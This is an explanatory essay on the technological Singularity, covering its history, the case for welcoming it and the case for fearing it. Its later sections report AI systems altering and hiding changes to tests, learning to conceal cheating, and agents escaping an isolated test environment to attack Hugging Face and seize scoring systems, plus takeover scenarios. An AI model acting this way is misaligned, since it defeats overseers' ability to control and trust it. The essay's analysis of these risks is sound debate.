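# The Singularity: whether to welcome or fear it, and whether humans can steer it

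## What is meant by the Singularity, and what the two questions ask

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition after which intelligence greater than any human's drives change faster than people can follow or predict. Most writers on the subject expect machines to bring it about. The debate concerns two questions: whether the Singularity would be good or bad for humanity, and whether people can shape it while they still hold power or only forecast it.

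A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what its makers, or humanity, want. Much of the fear in this debate is that a system could be very capable but badly aligned.

As of late 2026, AI systems do a good part of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic, a leading AI company, reported in June that its models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May, though people still direct the research. In July, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) belonging to Anthropic's rival OpenAI escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI software.

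### How the idea developed

In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point where the usual equations stop giving an answer, as at the centre of a black hole. The first known use of the word for human history comes from Ulam (1958), whose memorial article *John von Neumann* recalls a conversation with his fellow mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which life as people knew it could not go on. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own, as does Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from a project on the politics of new technology. It does not mention thinking machines. Ulam also records that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but that the new calamity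 he thought extremely likely soon afterwards did not happen.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who had broken German codes together during the war, brought machines into the idea of the Singularity. Turing said in 1951, in a passage that Transpolitica quotes, that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Good, a statistician, described how this might happen. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture at IBM, he imagined a machine that cost perhaps 100 million dollars and could design a better one. At that point, he said, an "explosion" would occur, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

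The most often quoted version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

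Under Good's condition, people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which would already have to be well disposed towards them. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI, points out that people who quote the passage tend to leave this condition out.

The argument also doesn't show that improvements would keep coming quickly. Good's definition implies only that the machine could design a better one. If each gain in intelligence makes the next one harder to find, the process may slow down instead of exploding. Good was overconfident about dates too. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

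Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied the word "singularity" to this event, first in a 1983 magazine article and then in the essay that made the term famous. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence: a single computer, a large network of computers with its users, a close coupling of people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Any of them would bring a point where "our old models must be discarded". He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this much faster still would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

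In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil shifted the emphasis from intelligent machines to accelerating technological change. Transpolitica quotes his definition of the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs (physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the cosmos), with the Singularity beginning in the fifth. He dated the Singularity to 2045. He expected people to keep up with the change by becoming mostly technological themselves.

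### Three meanings of one word

"The Singularity" can therefore mean accelerating change, a limit to prediction, or an intelligence explosion. People often use the three meanings interchangeably, but they are hard to reconcile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, objected in 2007 that Kurzweil extrapolates his trends past the point where Vinge says extrapolation fails. Whether the Singularity has already begun also depends on the meaning. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are now in the Singularity, but he described one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is a claim about acceleration. Showing that an intelligence explosion had begun would instead require evidence that AI systems were speeding up their own improvement.

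Whether humans can steer the Singularity also depends on which meaning is used. Suppose a company has built a system that does AI research as well as the company's staff. The company can put the system to work on a successor right away, or wait a year and use the time to check what goals the system is pursuing.

If the Singularity means accelerating change, the company's decision matters little, because progress comes from thousands of firms and laboratories and one firm's delay will hardly slow it. People can still steer how they adapt, through schools, laws and the sharing of the proceeds. They can adjust these choices every year, since no single moment settles the outcome.

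If the Singularity is a limit to prediction, the decision might greatly affect the outcome, but the company cannot steer toward a better one because it has no way to tell which choice is better.

An intelligence explosion makes the year of checking potentially more valuable than any later year. The system's aims may pass to its successors, and the staff can correct them now but perhaps not after several generations of machine-designed machines. So there is a chance to steer, it comes early, and a small number of people hold it. (This assumes that no rival is a few weeks behind. If one is, the year's delay may only change whose system goes first.)

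Arguments about steering go wrong when the meaning of "the Singularity" changes partway through. Even if a smooth historical curve implied that nothing can stop the Singularity, it would not follow that nobody can affect how an intelligence explosion begins. A trend across the whole economy may be very hard to change while people can still choose the aims of a particular machine.

### What there is to aim at if nobody can predict it

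If the Singularity is what Vinge means by it, nobody can predict anything beyond it, so there seems to be nothing there to welcome, fear or aim at. The novelist David Brin comes close to accepting this. Transpolitica quotes him distinguishing a "positive singularity", in which ordinary people can share in spectacular advances without compulsion, from a "negative" one, in which technology soars but in ways that people of our generation would find loathsome. Brin says nobody can prove that one path is likelier than the other, because any model we build now will miss the behaviour of a later and far more complex system.

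People can know something about an event without foreseeing its details. Transpolitica describes a terrorist who wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on random radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but the result will clearly be devastating. This shows that an unpredictable event can deserve fear. It does not show that anyone could steer the Singularity, because the bomb's effects are well known from physics and those of a superintelligence are not.

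Humans can steer the Singularity only if its starting conditions affect the outcome and people can see beforehand how. Transpolitica cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 of "singular points" at which an influence too small to measure decides a large result. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and a spark in a forest. A slight push can decide which valley the rock falls into, but Maxwell added that prediction becomes impossible at such a point, so whoever pushes the rock may not know what they are choosing. Vinge likewise writes that people are "the initiators", free to set the starting conditions, but concedes that the right nudge may not be clear.

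We can, however, predict more from an aim than from a push. Someone who hires an architect to design a house cannot foresee the drawings, but he can expect a house rather than a warehouse because that is what he asked for. Similarly, a machine whose makers succeed in giving it the aim of serving people is more likely to benefit people than one that is indifferent to them, even if nobody can guess what either will invent.

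This seems to be the right answer to the puzzle, but it depends heavily on the first machine's descendants keeping its aims. Transpolitica lists as an unsolved problem whether a "prime directive" of goodwill would survive in a system that rewrites its own code, and notes that philosophers, poets and engineers would disagree about what goodwill requires. If the aims drift badly over a few generations, the early choice loses most of its value and Brin's position looks much stronger.

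Vinge also doubts whether we could judge the new era good or bad, even if we could see what it would be like. He argues that our ideas of good and evil assume separate minds that stay much the same and exchange little information. Minds that could copy themselves, merge, and grow or shrink to suit a problem would not fit those assumptions.

He sets this doubt aside himself where living people are concerned, and judges by ordinary values. When he asks how bad the era after the Singularity could be, he answers "pretty bad" and gives human extinction as one possibility. He also describes the outcome one would most want, in which humans become their own successors, those who choose to stay unaltered are treated kindly, and lives become immensely long. The doubt has some force against verdicts on a remote future of merged minds, but much less against a preference about whether the people now alive,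 and their children, survive the transition.

### The questions, and four ways of answering them

The question of whether people can steer the Singularity doesn't specify which people, so the two questions become three: is the outcome good, can anyone influence it, and who decides? I. J. Good commented on all three.

Good wrote in 1959 that the intelligence explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. In 1965, he cited a colleague's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but he warned that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to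 dismantle an obsolete one, which extended the question beyond what is good for humanity.

In his 1959 lecture, Good proposed two ways to influence the outcome. The important thing, he said, would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He also wanted a longer transition. He suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was near a critical size. If so, the world would pass abruptly from having no very good machine to having a great many. Work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers would make the change more gradual and give people time to adapt.

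Good (1962) wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that there should sooner or later be only one of these machines, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. A few lines later he supposed that America and Russia had built the first two, and that the machines would meet at a summit conference and presumably decide to join into one. He called this a possible route to world government. The tone is playful, but the world's governments make the decision in the first passage, while the machines make it in the second.

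Answering the other two questions does not answer this one. A company might successfully steer towards a future that its staff think splendid, and everyone else could still ask who gave it the right to do so. Brin's definition of a positive singularity allows for this objection because it requires that nothing be compulsory.

Leaving aside who decides, the answers combine into four attitudes.

| | People can steer it | People cannot steer it |
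|---|---|---|
| It will probably be good | Good in 1965: human survival depends on building the machine early, provided it is docile | Kurzweil in 2005: exponential trends carry humanity to a merger with its technology |
| It will probably be bad | Vinge in 1993: nobody can prevent it, but people can influence how it starts | Good in 1998, as Barrat reports: competition between nations will let the machines take over |

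The placings of Kurzweil and Vinge are rough, because Kurzweil also wrote about dangers and how to defend against them, and Vinge had hopes as well as fears. Good's move from one corner of the table to the opposite one is better documented. His 1965 paper opened with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Barrat found a biographical note that Good wrote in the third person when he received a computing award at 82. There he said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings." He did not withdraw the idea of an intelligence explosion in the note.

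## The reasons for welcoming it

I. J. Good hoped in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would help humanity survive. Later optimists have promised more specific benefits, above all an end to most disease, faster science and material plenty. Nearly all of them say these benefits depend on some condition, and they disagree far more about the conditions than about the benefits.

### Longer lives and faster science

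Kurzweil's case rests largely on medicine. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he argued that biology was becoming an information technology, because scientists could read genes and would learn to rewrite them at will. He therefore expected medicine to improve exponentially, as information technologies do, and eventually to cure most diseases and then ageing. He thought people alive today might live long enough to benefit. Good care with present methods might keep them alive until biotechnology could add some years, and they might then live until microscopic robots could repair the body from inside. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he wrote that by about 2030 the most diligent people would gain at least a year of life expectancy for each year that passed.

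The weak step in Kurzweil's argument is from information to health. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about 100 million dollars in 2001 to under 1,000 dollars two decades later, but life expectancy in the United States has risen by only about two years since 2001. He can answer that exponential growth looks slow until late, which may be right but makes the claim hard to test in advance. His hope also depends on people merging with their technology and on defences staying ahead of misuse. He relied on such defences in his reply to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted to give up some technologies.

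Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out a more careful version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asked how much they would speed up science. He expected slow experiments, possible gaps in data, and laws and habits to limit progress. But he thought that a small number of discoveries drive most of the progress in biology, and that more talent could have made many of them years earlier. One of his examples was the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial defence system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He concluded that AI might fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, which would be enough to defeat nearly all infectious disease and most cancer, and perhaps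 to double the human lifespan.

Amodei described what could happen if everything went right, and he did not argue that it would. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), dealt with the dangers humanity would have to get past first. In September 2026 he called for slower AI development. He also told the UN Security Council to expect "profound progress in the near future" against ancient diseases, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. These two positions are consistent if the main thing that could prevent the cures is a disaster before they arrive.

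### Plenty, and who would receive it

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman argued that intelligence and energy have long limited what people can make. He predicted that both would be abundant in the 2030s, as AI made intelligence cheap and robots built data centres and more robots. He expected the change to be bearable because it would come gradually and people quickly get used to marvels. All this was conditional on developers solving alignment and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any one person, company or country.

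The second condition matters because abundance may not reach most people. Goods from a factory without workers may be cheap, but people whose work has lost its value still need money to buy them. Altman accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, and expected people in a much richer world to consider policies they could not afford before. But a country that can afford to share its wealth may choose not to. For example, combination drugs made HIV a manageable illness from 1996, but few people in Africa received them until the mid-2000s, after generic manufacturers cut prices and foreign donors paid. Amodei conceded in 2024 that he was less confident in AI's ability to reduce inequality than in its ability to invent.

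Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks markets spread the gains by themselves. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he cited the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions create. Nordhaus was measuring an economy in which rivals could copy inventions and most people earned wages, and neither condition is certain to hold after an intelligence explosion.

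Much would also depend on how the owners of the computers use them. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote in a post that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called on AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve people and customers rather than for recursive self-improvement (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). Serving customers would fall far short of serving everyone, but it would spread the use of the computers more widely than keeping them in the laboratory.

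### Protection from other dangers

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sharpened Good's hope of survival into an argument that it may be better to develop superintelligence early. Suppose humanity will sooner or later develop both superintelligence and another very dangerous technology, such as advanced nanotechnology. If the other technology comes first, people must survive it on their own and then survive superintelligence as well. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help with the other danger.

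Natural risks give little reason to hurry. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. He put the figure for engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. Most of the risk that a superintelligence could protect us from therefore comes from our own inventions, and AI that speeds up biology may bring some of them closer. Bostrom's condition was that the machine's makers make friendliness to people its highest aim, which is stricter than Good's requirement that it be docile.

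### What AI has delivered in mathematics

Altman also predicted in 2025 that the following year would probably bring systems that could find new insights. In mathematics, they came.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million award from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Up to 10,000 agents at a time worked on it for about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). They found that a smooth force can drive a fluid that starts at rest into a singularity, in the mathematical sense. The model was not available to the public. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every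 step. This check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

The credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of this work before its public release, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. On 20 November the two men announced a stronger solution of their own, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In early December mathematicians still had less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in the Riemann proof described below, according to a BBC report that Globes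 relayed in *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

OpenAI's next release was much larger, and its results were much less certain. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and selected the results it judged significant, as International Business Times explained in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent panel of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI did not endorse the results. A day after the release, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in one argument and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his specialty and found seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*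 (2026).

According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three failures in 722 would be a very good record, but nobody knows the true number yet, because careful review of major results takes months or years.

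The evidence is much stronger for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero and, through that, how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof using several independent checking programs, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also certified that the code states the hypothesis correctly, which matters because a valid Lean proof could be of a different theorem.

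Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Another team cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and called it correct, according to Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026). The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

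This is strong evidence that AI can do research at a level that optimists expected and many experts did not. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof, according to Understanding AI. It is weaker evidence of benefit. Many theorems that assumed the hypothesis are now proven, but no human yet fully understands the proof, and immediate practical uses are unlikely, as the Hindustan Times noted in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

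The larger hope is that the same ability will carry over to medicine and engineering, as Axios suggested in *AI is changing math* (2026). But *Understanding AI* suggests it may not carry far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

### Why a cure takes longer than a proof

Even if the ability carries over, biology has no equivalent of Lean. Lean's checker rests on a small core of code that applies the axioms of logic, as the Hindustan Times explained in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. It could check the Riemann proof within a day. To find out whether a molecule works, researchers have to test it in cells, then animals, then people, and wait for the results.

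In September, for example, Anthropic announced that some 950 AI agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. Beside one of these genes, in viruses that infect bacteria, an agent detected a string of repeated DNA, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic said the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. Human scientists did all the laboratory work and have not established what the system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they "don't demonstrate gene editing". No peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

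It may not have been a new discovery either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing, and shared key findings with Claude while using it for their work. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations, The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his findings.

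The dispute matters for Amodei's argument about speed. If Claude found the pattern unaided, the agents did in a day something close to what had taken a human team years. If Mestre's work reached the model by some route, AI saved much less time. In either case, nobody will benefit medically until experiments show what the system is good for.

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, according to *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025). Suppose that one takes 12 years, of which seven go on trials in people. If AI cut the other five years to nothing, the drug would still take seven years, so development would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Buntz also reports that Claude helped the drug company Novo Nordisk cut the time needed to document clinical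 studies from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, which is a large speedup but saves only about ten weeks.

The Covid-19 vaccines are evidence for both sides. Moderna settled its vaccine's design within days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American regulator authorised it in December, so almost all of the time went on testing and manufacture. But eleven months is far less than the ten years a vaccine often takes, and the institutions moved that quickly because they badly wanted to.

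Two other things support Amodei's estimate. First, more effective drugs need smaller trials. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Second, laboratories can test many drugs at the same time, so even if each still takes seven years, a great many could arrive in the eighth year.

Ageing is much harder, because a trial of an anti-ageing drug has to last until the volunteers age, unless doctors find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. Kurzweil expects simulated trials to replace human ones eventually. But scientists would first have to test the simulation against real bodies, which for ageing could take as many years as the simulation was meant to save.

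Five to ten years therefore seems plausible for many infectious diseases, where a good treatment has large effects that show quickly, but too short for ageing. Wang is more confident about the science, but he names the same obstacle, experimentation, which is most of the work in medicine. According to The Free Press Journal's summary, he argued in November that AI is now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field, and that the remaining gaps are specialist know-how, "plumbing and experimentation".

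### Whether guidance does harm

Amodei, Altman, Bostrom and Wang welcome the Singularity only if people guide it. Wang expects AI to contribute more to progress than anything else, but he rejects a "handover" of control to it and insists that the industry's present path is not inevitable. Kurzweil fits this group less clearly, because in his account the trends mostly bring the Singularity about and people mainly have to keep the dangers in check.

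Andreessen thinks guiding AI does harm. He argued in his manifesto that AI will save lives, so anyone who slows it down is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". His condition is that governments and worried experts must leave developers and markets alone, which is nearly the opposite of Amodei's. He counted the precautionary principle and talk of existential risk among the enemies of progress.

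Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, gives a broader reason for the same conclusion. The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped found this online movement in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Its founders regard markets and evolution as searches that find better arrangements than any planner could. Central control of AI, they say, would end that search early and give a few people control of the technology. The worry about concentrated control is serious, and Altman shares it. But a free search may find arrangements that suit only the winners. The founders of e/acc need not count that as a failure, because they professed no special loyalty to biological life.

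Delay certainly kills when a working treatment exists, but it can save lives when the treatment is untested. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe, and her refusal spared the United States nearly all the harm. Andreessen treats AI as a remedy already known to work. That is easier to believe of a program that searches DNA databases than of a superintelligence, which nobody has tested.

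How much a delay harms patients also depends on what slows medicine down. If every promising drug goes straight into trials, finding one a year later means curing patients a year later. If hundreds of candidates are already waiting for laboratories and volunteers, a drug found later may be tested almost as soon, because the queue will have shortened, and patients lose little. In that case, accelerationists could save more lives by speeding up trials than by opposing limits on AI, and some people who want those limits would support them.

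## The reasons for fearing it

Most people who fear the Singularity agree with the optimists that machines may become far more capable than people, but they worry about who would hold power afterwards. Machines with the wrong aims might take it, or a handful of people might rule through machines that obey them. People might also lose their influence slowly, without anyone seizing power, as employers and governments stop needing them.

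### Why a machine might turn against its makers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, makes the best-known case for expecting machines to take over. They argue that if anyone makes a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. It could do so without hating people, because its own goals would lead it to take the land, energy and raw materials that they use.

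The argument starts from the claim that AI will not stop at the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. It adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Go is a favourable example because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won. But the mathematical results of autumn 2026 make it hard to believe in a general barrier at the human level.

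Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that greater intelligence does not bring better aims. Reasoning can show how to reach a goal, but not which goal to have. A superintelligence would presumably understand human morality very well, but it might not act on that understanding, just as a swindler knows what his victims want and cheats them anyway. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Soares described users whose AI had altered the test that checked its solution to a programming problem. When they told it to solve the problem instead, they reported, it admitted the mistake, then altered the test again and hid the change, which suggests that it knew what they wanted.

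Almost any aim also gives a machine a reason to acquire power. (Here, a machine has an aim if it reliably chooses the actions that bring something about, whether or not it feels any desire.) A machine that aims to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switches it off. Suppose it can either let its makers switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among 99 others. If each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to be the one that suits its aim best, it will do better by staying on in 99 cases out of 100. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

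The weakness of the result is that developers do not pick aims at random. They might succeed in training a system to accept being switched off. According to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Turner himself thinks alignment research is going better than expected, though he still puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent.

Much depends on whether developers can give a machine the aim they intend. Yudkowsky and Soares say developers can't, because companies grow an AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its answers score well. Nobody writes the aims down or can yet read them reliably from the numbers.

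Suppose a company rewards an assistant whenever users approve of its answers. The assistant would score well whether it cared about the users, only about their approval, or only about the score. Training does not select between these three kinds of assistant as long as they behave alike. They behave differently later, when flattery or cheating becomes the easier way to score. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception.

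Punishing a model for cheating may only teach it to hide the cheating. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating. A capable system with the wrong aims would also have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. According to Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, there will probably be some warning signs before that, but they could easily be ambiguous, at a time when companies have strong reasons to release their systems quickly.

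The weakest step in the argument is the one from flawed aims to everyone's death. Systems that learn from human writing may pick up many ordinary human concerns along with some bad habits, and a machine that cared about people imperfectly might treat them badly without wiping them out. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the theory makes no prediction that could prove it wrong before the catastrophe. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the debate, but their objection was fair in November 2025.

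### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing new models on cybersecurity tasks in an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), the agents had found that cheating was the quickest way to complete their tasks, and that the evaluators would penalise cheating if they noticed it. The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week they had control of parts of OpenAI's own systems and were giving themselves high scores. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged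 AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

This is good evidence for one part of the takeover argument. Training produced systems that pursued a score by means their makers had forbidden and took control of computers because control was useful. This is not evidence that the systems wanted to harm people.

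Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, thinks the alarm is overdone. He argues that in most of the worrying incidents the developers had removed the usual safeguards, and he compares this to crash-testing cars without seatbelts or airbags and concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. He is right that the agents people use every day work under more restrictions. But the isolation of this test was also a safeguard, and when it failed, the test damaged another company.

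### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano thinks the agents acted almost as they would if they were trying to take over. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series on AI safety, speaking only for himself.

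Paul Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals of their own and make the decisions that humans make today, and that nobody can stop them. His main evidence is how models respond to training. They increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores, and when developers penalise the cheating, they sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He does not think anyone can yet count on any of the proposed remedies, including the method he helped to invent, which he told BetaKit will "probably break down at some point" (*Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*).

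In July, the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano asks what would happen if the same failure occurred with the systems of 2028. People would be the most likely source of interference with the scores, and the systems would prefer them distracted, or dependent on equipment the systems had already hacked. The systems might seize one company, spread through the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, El Diario de Sonora reports.

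He expects such systems to be much stronger than today's. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than there had been in the previous decade. He asks what would follow if the same happened in machine learning, which is messier and needs more computing power but attracts far more money. If progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

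Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and as easily as they can. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he does not expect them to take the very fastest path, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Some reports, including El Diario de Sonora's, leave out the condition about speed, which makes his estimate look like an unconditional prediction. He also says that he has no quantitative model and no comparable past events to draw on, so the figure is a rough judgment by someone who knows the field very well.

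Many people stop agreeing with him when he moves from a hacked test to a global catastrophe, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out. Mowshowitz finds this step plausible but lists several ways the outcome could be better. A system might stop once it gets its high score, or hold back because of the risks. People might also notice the problem while they could still reverse it.

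The incident does not show which ending is more likely, because the agents' restraint towards people has two possible explanations. People may not have been in their way, in which case stronger agents with longer tasks would eventually encounter people who were. Or training may have made the agents somewhat reluctant to harm people, which would be much better news if that reluctance survives in stronger systems. Researchers could learn more by testing whether agents still hold back when a person is preventing them from getting a high score.

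### The sceptics' case against takeover

In the autumn the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in public over several of these premises. Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 20 per cent, had challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined and wrote to him instead.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has given a good reason why improvement should stop just short of the human level. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor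 explains about 80 per cent of the differences between AI models on any given test. He adds that in 2022 he predicted larger models would overcome GPT-3's simple errors, while Pinker guessed that they would not.

Alexander has the stronger argument. The single factor does not show that the improvement will continue, but a takeover would require only a machine that beats people at a few things, such as hacking, persuasion and planning, rather than one that knows everything. Pinker's point about experiment holds up better, and the slow progress from AI discoveries to medicines supports it. It is a reason to expect some delay before a machine could make new weapons, for example, but a much shorter delay before it could break into computers.

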